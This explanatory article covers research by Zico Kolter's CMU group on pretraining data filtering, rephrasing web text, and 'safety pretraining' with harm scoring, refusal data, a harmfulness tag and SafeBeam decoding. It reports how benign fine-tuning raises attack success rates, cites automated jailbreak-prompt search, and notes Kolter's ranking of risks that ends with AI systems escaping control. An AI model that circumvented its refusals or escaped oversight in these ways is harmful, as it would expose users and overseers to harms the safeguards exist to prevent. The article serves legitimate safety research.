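# Zico Kolter's work on data curation and safety pretraining for language models

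## What is pretraining data curation, and why does Kolter's group study it?

Pretraining data curation means choosing, weighting and rewriting the text a language model learns from in the first and longest stage of its training. Developers do it mostly to get a more capable model from a given amount of computing. Some researchers also do it for safety, changing the text so that the finished model is less likely to help with harmful requests. Zico Kolter's group has worked on curation for both purposes. Kolter heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

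### From web text to chatbot

Pretraining starts from a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or decent, so a token from a harassing forum post counts as much as one from an encyclopaedia article. Anyone who wants a better-behaved model without changing the formula will therefore look to change the text.

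Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or five more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, and often on human preferences. For the latter, people compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers usually also teach the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

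Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They then post-trained it on about 200,000 ordinary conversations and two collections of safety examples.

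Raw web text contains too much repetition and junk to use as it is, so curators filter it by scoring documents and dropping those on the wrong side of a threshold. Early filters were simple rules. *AutoData* (2026), a paper on automating data selection, lists later methods: deduplication, classifiers that grade quality, and selecting documents by how well a model already predicts them. Curators also weight the sources, deciding, for instance, how much code to include relative to news. They may also use a language model to rephrase a web page while keeping its information, or to generate new text from it.

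Current pipelines combine all of these. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes a pipeline with quality filters, deduplication, a data mixture set by subject domain, difficulty scores that let training go from easier to harder documents, and synthetic text. The developers raised the share of software-engineering and tool-use data because they wanted the model to carry out long tasks. They also mixed instruction-style examples into the later part of pretraining, which makes the distinction between pretraining and post-training less sharp.

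Safety has traditionally been a small part of data curation. The usual measures are profanity checkers and lists of blocked web addresses. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) points out that these miss subtler harm, and sets out the group's proposal to build safety into the base model. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested an earlier form of this idea in 2023. They attached human-preference scores to pretraining text for models of about 100 million parameters, and got less toxic output than they did by fine-tuning after pretraining.

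### Attack success rate and benign fine-tuning

Most experiments in this line of research report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Suppose a tester has 200 requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as drafting a threatening letter to a neighbour. After post-training, the chatbot complies with 6 of them, so its ASR is 3%. A tutoring company then trains the chatbot further on a few thousand school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and it gets better at mathematics. When the tester sends the same 200 requests again, the chatbot complies with 50, an ASR of 25%.

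Researchers call the tutoring company's step benign fine-tuning, which means further training on harmless data. This can weaken the model's refusals as a side effect, and the company might never notice because its mathematics tests would show only improvement. Kolter's group uses GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, for this step in its experiments.

An ASR depends on which requests are used and who judges the answers (often another language model), so ASRs from different papers are rarely directly comparable. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the number means little without measures of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and general ability. Base models need a different test because they have not learned to respond to requests. Maini and colleagues rewrote existing harmful requests as the openings of texts and measured how often the model continued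 them.

### "Alignment is not unlearning"

Kolter's group began studying pretraining data after working on problems that appear in models after pretraining. In 2023 Andy Zou, Kolter and four co-authors showed that an automated search could find prompts that made chatbots comply with requests they normally refused, and that these prompts often worked on other chatbots too. In January 2024 Pratyush Maini, Kolter and three others published TOFU, a test of unlearning (making a model forget particular material) that uses biographies of invented authors. None of the methods they tried removed the material effectively.

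Maini and colleagues argue from results like these that it is better to address harmful material during pretraining. They reason that a model trained on raw web text learns harmful material along with everything else. Post-training makes harmful output rarer but doesn't remove what the model learned, and attempts to remove it afterwards have not worked well. Their slogan for this argument is "Alignment is not unlearning", where "alignment" means the safety part of post-training.

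The claim about post-training has good support. Sam and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and co-authors, who found in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response and that ordinary fine-tuning can undo it. Maini and colleagues also saw fine-tuning weaken safety training in their own models. Attacks on all the models had a low success rate after safety training, but fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, nearly quadrupled that rate for the model with conventional pretraining.

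It is less clear what stays behind. Maini and colleagues variously describe it as unsafe information, harmful capabilities and unsafe behaviours, which call for different remedies. The group rewrites most harmful documents and deliberately keeps their information, whereas the obvious remedy for dangerous information would be to delete the documents. For example, they want a model to know about the Holocaust and treat it as the tragedy it was. So the method addresses behaviour, specifically a model's tendency to continue a harmful text in the same spirit. A model trained this way could still hold a good deal of dangerous knowledge.

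The failure of post-training doesn't show that pretraining will do better. Further training wears away refusals that a model learned late, and it might do the same to those learned early. Maini and colleagues respond with the "Outer Onion Hypothesis", which says that post-training can peel off risks near the surface of a model's behaviour but hardly touches what the model absorbed in early pretraining. They motivate it by comparing models to children, who first learn about violence and injustice in classrooms, with explanation, and who learn to avoid bad company. Sachin Goyal, a co-author, made the same comparison in an April 2025 talk at the Indian Institute of Science, which IISc's *Safety Pretraining* (2025) summarises.

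The comparison is a fair reason to run the experiment, but weak evidence of how it will turn out. The more relevant test is to give models with different pretraining the same fine-tuning and compare the results. Even those results need careful interpretation, because pretraining tends to include far more safety data than post-training. The group generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, so an effect of the amount of data could be mistaken for an effect of introducing it early.

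Maini came to the question from research on memorisation, or what a network retains of individual training documents. In *Rethinking LLM Alignment*, the abstract of a May 2025 seminar at Stanford, Maini (2025) presented that research as the reason to want "natively safe models" instead of harmful ones with "patches of alignment" on top.

### Who did the work

Maini, a doctoral student in Kolter's department at the time of that seminar, is an author of every paper on data in this series. Kolter is an author of all of them except the paper on rephrasing web pages, which appeared in January 2024. Maini wrote that paper with Apple researchers while interning there, and the later safety work builds on it.

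In April 2024 Goyal, Maini, Zachary Lipton, Aditi Raghunathan and Kolter published their scaling laws for data filtering, which describe how the right amount of filtering depends on the length of training. *Safety Pretraining* followed in April 2025, together with SafeLM, a family of small models that the group trained with its own method. Maini, Goyal and Dylan Sam contributed equally to the paper, and their coauthors included Alexander Robey, Lipton, Zou and Kolter. The final version, in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, adds Matt Fredrikson as an author. Sam led the 2026 study of when in pretraining to introduce safety data, with Goyal, Maini, Robey and Kolter. Of these three papers, Raghunathan worked only on the scaling laws.

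Several of these people also have ties to companies with an interest in the subject. Maini is a founding member of DatologyAI, which works on data curation, and the 2025 preprint also lists the company as a second affiliation for Robey. Zou's second affiliation in the preprint is Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Fredrikson, a CMU professor, is its chief executive, according to Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, and Kolter is its chief technical adviser. These ties do not count against the results, but they make independent tests more valuable. The group has made such tests easier by releasing its safety classifier and main datasets.

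### What Kolter has said himself

Kolter has said little in public about pretraining data. His clearest endorsement is in the abstract of *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (Kolter, 2025), an invited talk at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract lists safety pretraining among several directions that "are making progress", along with defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and ways to stop others from copying a model through its outputs. The abstract of *Recent Advances in AI Safety and Robustness* (Kolter, 2025), a colloquium at Caltech that May, describes much the same programme. Neither abstract gives an argument for working on pretraining in particular.

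Kolter (2025) had earlier made a remark that bears indirectly on data curation in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a February 2025 conversation that the research organisation FAR.AI published. He expects the first AI risk to be outsiders manipulating someone else's system, followed by users putting a system to malicious use, and then systems escaping control. Discussing biological weapons, which fall under malicious use, he said that "cutting out all knowledge of bio from our models" was not tenable and, he thought, not right either. The same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, and nobody forbids it to humans. He added that the field still had to work out the right mitigations.

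This is consistent with his co-authors' preference for rewriting over deleting. But Kolter did not bring up pretraining data in that conversation, and someone can object to removing all of biology and still favour filtering out its most dangerous parts.

In May 2026, Kolter told the investor Matt Turck on *The MAD Podcast* that when a model is not good enough at something, a developer can usually wait for the next one. He said this has not worked for robustness: "You can't just sort of trust models to get safer by getting bigger." The quotation comes from a transcript of the interview's opening in *AI 行业热点* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of AI news. His argument supports deliberate safety work of any kind, at any stage of training. Turck's list of topics for the interview includes OpenAI's release reviews, jailbreaks, AI agents and self-improving models, but not pretraining data.

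## How much web data should be filtered out, and what does rewriting it add?

Strict filtering leaves better data but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat what is left. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) worked out when the harm from repetition outweighs the benefit of higher quality. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, rather than language models. Later work determined how much of the result carries over to text.

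### Where strict filtering stops paying

The group started from a pool of 128 million web image-caption pairs in DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing training data. They trained models on budgets of 32 million to 640 million samples, counting repeats, and tested them on 18 image classification and retrieval tasks. Because each budget is fixed, a stricter filter means the remaining pairs are repeated more often, not that training is shorter. With a budget of 128 million samples, for example, a model trains on each pair ten times if the filter keeps 12.8 million.

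The first filter imitates the one behind LAION, a widely used image dataset. It keeps the roughly 10% of image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model rates as most closely matched. After 128 million samples seen, a model trained on this subset scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the whole pool. The lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By that point, the model trained on the filtered subset had seen each pair about 35 times.

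### A scaling law with a half-life

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls with more training. The usual form is

y = a·n^b + d

where y is the error, n is the number of samples seen, a is a constant and d is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent b is negative, and the further it lies below zero, the faster the error falls. Goyal and colleagues therefore use b as their measure of data utility.

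This formula treats all data as fresh and equally good. To account for repetition, they assume that utility decays exponentially each time the model sees the same sample again:

b(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b(k+1) is the utility on pass k+1, and τ is the half-life, the number of repeats it takes to halve the utility. A more varied pool should have a longer half-life. Each pass j multiplies the removable part of the error by (n_j/n_(j−1))^(b_j), where n_j is the number of samples seen by the end of that pass.

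When a developer mixes p pools of equal size, the law averages their utilities and multiplies each half-life by p. The half-life grows because CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images. A pool p times as large has p² times as many comparisons, but one pass over it takes only p times as much compute, so the model needs p times as many passes to use them up. The group also tested scaling the half-life by other powers of p, and the first power fit best.

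To fit the law, they ranked the pool with T-MARS, an earlier method of theirs that scores how well an image and its caption match after masking any text in the image. They split the top 40% into four subsets of 12.8 million pairs each and trained models on each subset for two to ten passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth, −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, and −0.14 for web data overall. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful for further training than the fourth-best tenth.

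An example that assumes a half-life of τ = 4 for both pools shows how this happens. After four passes over the best pool, the size of its utility has fallen from 0.18 to 0.09. The same compute would allow two passes over each of the best and fourth pools. Their average utility starts at 0.14 and their half-life is now 8, so the next pass has a utility of 0.14 × (1/2)^(2/8), or about 0.118. The table continues the calculation, measuring compute in passes over a single pool. Its last column shows the mixture without the longer half-life.

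| Compute so far | Best pool alone | Best and fourth mixed | Mixed, half-life still 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.099 | 0.070 |

These utilities apply only to the next pass. The model trained on the best pool alone learned more from its early passes, so a model trained on the mixture needs further training to match its total error.

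The group predicted how mixtures of the four pools would perform from fits to the individual pools, without training on any mixture first. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the predicted best choice was the top 10% of the data for budgets below 100 million samples, the top 20% up to about 350 million and the top 30% beyond that. In actual training runs, the top 10% did best at 32 million and the top 30% at 640 million, as predicted. Even the longest run did best with 70% of the data discarded. The crossover at 450 million shows that one fixed cut-off was wrong for that budget, but it doesn't show that filtering itself hurts.

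The group notes that they used only one batch size (4,096), although CLIP results vary considerably with batch size. They also don't know whether the fitted values would hold for a pool 100 times larger, and they expect the crossover could come much later in a bigger pool. When they applied the law to existing CLIP models trained on up to 34 billion samples, it predicted the errors closely. This supports their treatment of repetition at scale but doesn't test the choice of cut-off.

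### Does the trade-off hold for text?

Language models don't learn by comparing pairs, so the argument for longer half-lives doesn't apply to them (see the last column of the table). Without longer half-lives, mixing pools helps less. In the example, the mixture still overtakes the best pool, but later.

Kolter's own step from images to text concerns how to mix sources, and discards nothing. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, with Kolter as senior author, adjust the mixture while the model is training. They work with the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. For each source k, they fit a small scaling law to the training loss so far:

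L_k(n) = ε_k + β_k·n^(−α_k)

The term ε_k is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Differentiating gives the expected improvement per sample, α_k·(L_k(n) − ε_k)/n. A source scores highly if the model is learning it quickly and still has a lot left to learn. Subtracting ε_k matters for code, which is so predictable that its loss is low even when the model still has much to learn from it. An earlier method that sampled whatever had the highest loss reached a loss of 1.54 on GitHub code, compared with 1.40 for the new method.

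The algorithm multiplies this score by the source's natural share of the collection and by a credit factor that grows with how often the source has been used recently. Without that factor, a source could get credit for progress that came from training on other sources. The algorithm then averages the result over time, gives every source at least 1% of the mixture, and refits the laws as training goes on. This added 20 minutes to a run of three and a half days. Rival methods first train a small extra model to find the mixture, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours.

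The gains were small. A 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0% on seven tasks, compared with 58.5% when each source was sampled in proportion to its size. At 124 million parameters, the scores were 47.0% and 46.3%. The larger model won on four of the seven tasks but was slightly worse at predicting held-out text from the Pile. Proportional sampling came second at both sizes, and Jiang and colleagues point out that few papers on data selection had included it as a baseline.

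One of their comparisons gave every source equal weight, which meant repeating the small ones. The resulting score was 0.6 points lower than with proportional sampling in the short training run at 124 million parameters, and 2.8 points lower in the longer run at 1.3 billion. The larger gap is what one would expect if small sources become less useful with repetition.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) directly tested how strictly to filter language models' training data, ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations in training) to 30% at 10²³. Over that range, the best amount to keep grew about 1.8 times with each tenfold increase in compute.

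The direction matches the CLIP result, but the cause has to be different, because these models never saw a document twice. Larger models seem to learn things from noisy text that smaller ones can't. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained for longer, the best cut-off moved much more slowly. So the 2024 rule still holds for text, but its half-life explains only part of the effect.

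In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on unfiltered and filtered web text. They took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for many passes on the raw text and on each filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any of the filtered versions. With enough training, a model of that size even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

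For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, however, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text would overtake training on text from a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated this figure from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. They judged models mainly by how well they predict ordinary text, without any post-training, so their argument applies to quality filters and has little bearing on safety filters.

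In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, however, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) got significantly better results at their largest budget by repeating filtered text than by training on the larger set it came from. They had adjusted weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to the number of repeats. If this result holds, a half-life depends on the training recipe as well as the data, and one measured with an untuned recipe may be too short. But Mohri and colleagues also tuned weight decay, and still found that raw text eventually gave better results than filtered text.

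### Rewriting instead of discarding

Filtering out badly written pages also discards the information in them. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the information and change the writing. Their method, WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), has Mistral-7B, a small open chat model, paraphrase passages from C4, a cleaned collection of web text. It uses four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because longer ones tended to lose information when paraphrased.

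The new model then trains on originals and rewrites in equal parts, with the originals included so that it can still handle typos and untidy formatting. Models trained only on rewrites did as well on general question-answering tasks but were clearly worse at predicting many kinds of real text.

Maini, Seto and colleagues report that WRAP makes pretraining about three times faster. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4% on eight general tasks, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the same 85 billion tokens of C4 without rewrites. A model trained on twice as much real text, also without rewrites, averaged 47.3%.

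About two-fifths of that two-point gain comes from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The group suggests that the rewriting model, Mistral, may correct misconceptions as it paraphrases, which would mean some of the gain is knowledge passed down from Mistral. They checked for this by using an automatic similarity score to compare the meaning of originals and rewrites, and found them close. But a rewrite that corrected one fact and was otherwise faithful could easily still score as close to the original.

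The paper gives two figures for the improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The abstract reports an average improvement of more than 10% across parts of the Pile, while the body reports about 50%. The abstract's figure is for equal pretraining compute, a condition the sentence in the body doesn't state. That may account for some of the gap, but the main text never reconciles the two figures. The lower one is safer to quote. On C4 itself, perplexity got slightly worse.

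The claim of threefold speed also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. Producing 85 billion rewritten tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, whereas training one 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 6,000. Training three times faster would save 4,000 of those 6,000 hours, so rewriting for one small model used far more compute than it saved. For a 13-billion-parameter model, which the group estimated would take 30,000 GPU-hours to train, the savings would have roughly matched the compute used for rewriting. The case for WRAP in 2024 depended on reusing the text for many models and on rewriting becoming more efficient.

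### Rephrasing since 2024

Rewriting web data did become cheaper and more common. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents the German-first language model ELMOD, describes rephrasing as standard practice. ELMOD's developers rewrote 84 billion tokens of German text that a classifier had marked as educationally weak. Models trained only on the rewrites performed about as well as models trained on text that had originally scored higher. This result is encouraging for languages where developers can't simply collect more pages.

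*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), also from CMU, has the most careful comparison. Yu and Xiong suspected that prompting a model to paraphrase isn't enough, because it drops details and reduces the variety of the originals. So they used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter with only 1 billion parameters, rewarding it for raising a document's quality score while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. They rewrote 72 billion tokens, kept the best-scoring rewrites and mixed them in equal parts with the best originals.

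Across 22 tasks, the resulting models scored 3.7% to 14.5% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the originals alone. The gain was largest at 400 million parameters and smallest at 2.8 billion, so it is unclear how much of it would remain at the size of a commercial model. In an ablation at 400 million parameters, removing the faithfulness rewards eliminated most of the gain.

WRAP did poorly in the same tests. It helped slightly at 400 million parameters and made almost no difference at 1.4 billion. At 2.8 billion it scored 0.340, compared with 0.354 for the originals alone, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yu and Xiong blame limited diversity and a poor match with the original text. Their results may understate WRAP's value, because they tested only the Wikipedia style, and the question-and-answer style had worked better in the original paper. Their baseline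 was also stricter, since it used only the top-scoring tenth of its pool, and rewriting adds less when the originals are already good.

In their work, nearly two-thirds of the rewrites that passed the quality filter came from documents the same filter would have rejected. A developer who can repair rejected pages has less need to choose between repeating good text and including bad text.

Yu and Xiong needed 727 hours on H100 GPUs for the 72 billion tokens, including training the rewriter. They estimated that WRAP would need 2,095 hours for the same job, and a rival method with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter would need 63,360. WRAP originally took 25,000 hours on older A100 GPUs for a similar amount of text, so much of the fall since 2024 must come from faster chips and software. They also tested whether the compute used for rewriting would have been better used for ordinary training. At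 1.4 billion parameters, the model with rewrites scored 0.297, while a model trained with the same total compute on four times as many tokens of original text scored 0.279.

Other work also supports using small models for rewriting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares rewriting prompts and models, and finds that rewriters with 12 to 27 billion parameters use 5 to 10 times as much compute as smaller ones and mostly give worse results. The prompt mattered more than the rewriter's size, and the best prompts asked for a math problem, an FAQ, a table or a tutorial. The researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours.

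The largest reported gains are from *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Maini's company, DatologyAI. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, an open web dataset, up to 7.7 times faster. It matched one trained on Nemotron-Synth, itself a synthetic dataset, 2.7 times faster. The second comparison is more informative about the current state of the method, and the company has an obvious interest in both.

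These studies all evaluate rewriting by its effect on models' general ability, and for that purpose unnoticed changes to a page's meaning are a problem. Maini, Seto and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that developers could also use rewriting to put desirable attributes such as fairness directly into the text, without changing the training algorithm. *Safety Pretraining* applies that idea to harmful documents.

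## How does safety pretraining work, and what did its first experiments find?

Maini and colleagues sort web documents by how harmful they are. Harmless text goes into pretraining unchanged. A language model rewrites mildly and moderately harmful text as lessons, and turns the worst text into refusals and essays on ethics. They also mark harmful text with a special token, so that developers can later steer the trained model away from writing such text.

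### Scoring documents for harm

Every document gets a safety score from 0 to 5. The group wrote a scoring guide and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply it to a sample of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. Text with a score of 0 suits any audience. Mild swearing gets a 1, and a 2 covers minor insults, passing mentions of politics or religion, and medical or financial advice without a disclaimer. Stereotypes and moderate violence count as 3, extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories as 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for crimes as 5. This makes "harmless" a narrow category that could exclude a local news story for mentioning a candidate's religion.

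To score a whole pretraining corpus, the group used two smaller classifiers: Qwen 2.5-7B, an open chat model that follows the same guide, and a much smaller text-embedding model fine-tuned on labelled examples, including 4chan posts and other toxic comments. They gave each document the higher of the two scores. Together the classifiers caught 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, compared with 89% for Qwen alone and 77% for the embedding model alone. A profanity checker like the one the Pile's creators used caught 3%.

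The pair often gives a higher score to text that GPT-4o-mini rated 0. The group accepted these false alarms to miss as little harm as possible. Some models the group tried and rejected were worse. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "potential radiation exposure", and another gave kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity.

The two classifiers together are less accurate at judging how harmful a document is. They scored a quarter of the documents that GPT-4o-mini rated 3 or above as below 3. A document scored too low may get the wrong kind of rewriting, but it enters pretraining unchanged only if both classifiers score it 0. All these rates measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they don't account for GPT-4o-mini's own mistakes in judging harm.

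The group also proposes that anyone who releases a dataset publish a "data safety report card" with it. The card shows the distribution of safety scores and the number of times per million tokens that phrases from 14 categories of harm occur. The phrase counts are crude. For example, the list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", so a page that offers help raises the count.

### Turning harmful pages into lessons and refusals

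The group adapted WRAP's rephrasing idea for text with scores of 1 to 3. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote each document in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends, usually for middle-school pupils. The group instructed it to keep all the ideas, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Early prompts for a summary lost too much detail, and prompts for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens.

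One of the group's examples starts from a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third lies on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a very painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism.

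In this example, the original page describes a murder without comment, while the rewrite makes clear that it was wrong. But the printed excerpt of the conversation leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

The group turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues for a dataset called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, a user asks for something based on the original text, such as help with a fraud, and an assistant politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. To make the dialogues more varied, the group often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. Llama then rewrote the dialogues as articles in the style of educational websites, and these articles make up the Moral Education dataset. They focus on the ethical principle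 rather than the particular request.

### The harmfulness tag and SafeBeam

The last step adds a harmfulness tag, a special token that appears only in unsafe text. The group inserted it at random positions, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the text's length, or about 100 in a 2,048-token training sequence. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest ASR. Because the model is trained to predict every token, it learns to expect the tag in harmful passages.

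In a 2023 experiment, Korbak and colleagues marked both good and bad text, then asked the model for the good kind. Maini's group marks only the bad text and steers the model away from producing it.

The steering happens in SafeBeam, a way of generating text that checks how likely the tag is to come next. Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The dog next door kept me awake again, so tonight I will". It has four candidates for the next word, with these invented probabilities:

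| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows |
|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| frighten | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| record | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| wear | 0.10 | 0.01 |

SafeBeam first drops the half of the candidate words with the highest tag probabilities, "poison" and "frighten". It then keeps "record", the more likely of the remaining two, even though "wear" has a slightly lower tag probability. Without the tag, the most likely word would have been "poison".

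SafeBeam develops several versions of the text at once and repeats this step at every token. Sam and colleagues later ran it with ten versions. Generation stopped if the model itself produced the tag, and the researchers suggest that a deployed system could then give a fixed safe reply.

SafeBeam always drops half of the candidates, whatever their tag probabilities are. This means two continuations survive even if all four are harmful, and it may discard the best of four harmless ones over a tiny difference. It also needs more computation than ordinary beam search, because it has to run the model on every candidate to find the tag's probability.

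### Results at three stages

The group trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, following the recipe of SmolLM2, an open family of small language models. Training ran for 600 billion tokens, according to the *SafeLM-1.7B* model card from Kolter's lab, locuslab. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, except that models pretrained with the tag were also trained on some tagged examples to preserve the association.

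The group measured ASR on the base models, again after post-training, and a third time after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K:

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Maini and colleagues give their main result as a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%. This matches the bottom row, apart from a rounding difference, and depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, the safety-pretrained model's ASR was 23.0%, so the change in pretraining accounts for about 16 of the 30 points and SafeBeam for nearly 15. The group's statement that the standard base model's ASR was four times as high, at 44% compared with 11%, also depends on SafeBeam. Without it, the standard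 model's ASR was about one and a half times as high.

The relevant figure depends on who controls the model. A company that runs it on its own servers can use SafeBeam for every answer, but someone who downloads it can generate text without SafeBeam, so 23.0% better indicates what they would get. The base model on locuslab's card probably can't use SafeBeam, since its file name lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not the tag.

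All the models looked safe after post-training, which Maini and colleagues call a "false sense of safety". The results after fine-tuning on school mathematics support this, but their text understates the increases shown in their chart. They write that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success rate, but the chart shows it rising about 24-fold, from 1.6% to 38.8%. They also call the increase for safety-pretrained models marginal, although it went from 0.7% to 23.0% with ordinary generation and from zero to 8.3% with SafeBeam.

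Fine-tuning brought every model most of the way back to its ASR as a base model. The standard model returned to 88% of that level, the safety-pretrained model to 80%, and the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam to 72%. These percentages are rough, because the base models had to continue harmful openings while the later models had to answer requests. But they suggest that safety pretraining helped mainly by lowering the level to which a model returns, and did much less to make the refusals from post-training last. This is a weaker result than making refusals survive fine-tuning, but it is compatible with the group's Outer Onion Hypothesis, in which post-training only changes the surface.

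The benchmarks in these tests are collections of harmful requests. The April 2025 version of the paper has no results for the automated search for jailbreak prompts that Zou and Kolter published in 2023, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the models resist determined attackers.

### What each step contributed

The group trained models on progressively richer data to separate the effects of the steps, and measured each model's attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on GSM8K. None of these models used the tag. General ability is the average score on nine benchmarks, which the group reported for refusals and moral education only as a combined step.

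| Pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Harmless text only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |

The last ASR is 23.0% in the chart but 20.0% in the text. The chart's figure is probably right, because it matches the result for safety pretraining in the main experiment. The text also says moral education brought the largest gain, which is wrong with either number. Adding rephrased text to the harmless text lowered ASR by 10.2 points, and adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education then lowered it by only 2.1, or 5.1 if the 20.0% figure is right. A difference of 2 points between two training runs could easily be due to chance.

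This undercuts the group's suggestion that with moral education the model "begins to internalize principles" instead of only following rules. The essays made the least difference of the three additions, and an attack success rate can't distinguish a model that has learned a principle from one that has learned to refuse more often. The essays might have made more difference if the group had added them before the refusals, because a step's effect can depend on what is already in the mixture.

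The group also tested whether the tag has to be introduced during pretraining. They compared their model, pretrained with the tag, with a standard model that was given the tag only in post-training. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model pretrained with the tag and about 30% for the standard model. Maini and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour acquired in pretraining persists through later training.

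However, the 8% comes from the full method, including the rewritten text, refusals and essays, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. Those data steps alone lowered ASR by almost 16 points in the main experiment, so much of the 22-point gap may be unrelated to when the tag was introduced. A cleaner comparison would use the same rewritten data in both models and change only when the tag is introduced.

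### Must a model read about harm to refuse it?

The most surprising result is that training only on the harmless text made the model less safe, raising the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. The group's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. If so, developers who delete harmful text could be making their models less safe.

The explanation is plausible, but this model's post-training did include harmful requests, paired with refusals. The explanation therefore works only if a model needs exposure to harmful material before post-training. The group also reports only the final ASR for this model. Without its ASR as a base model and after post-training, readers can't tell whether it was more likely to comply from the beginning or lost its refusals more easily.

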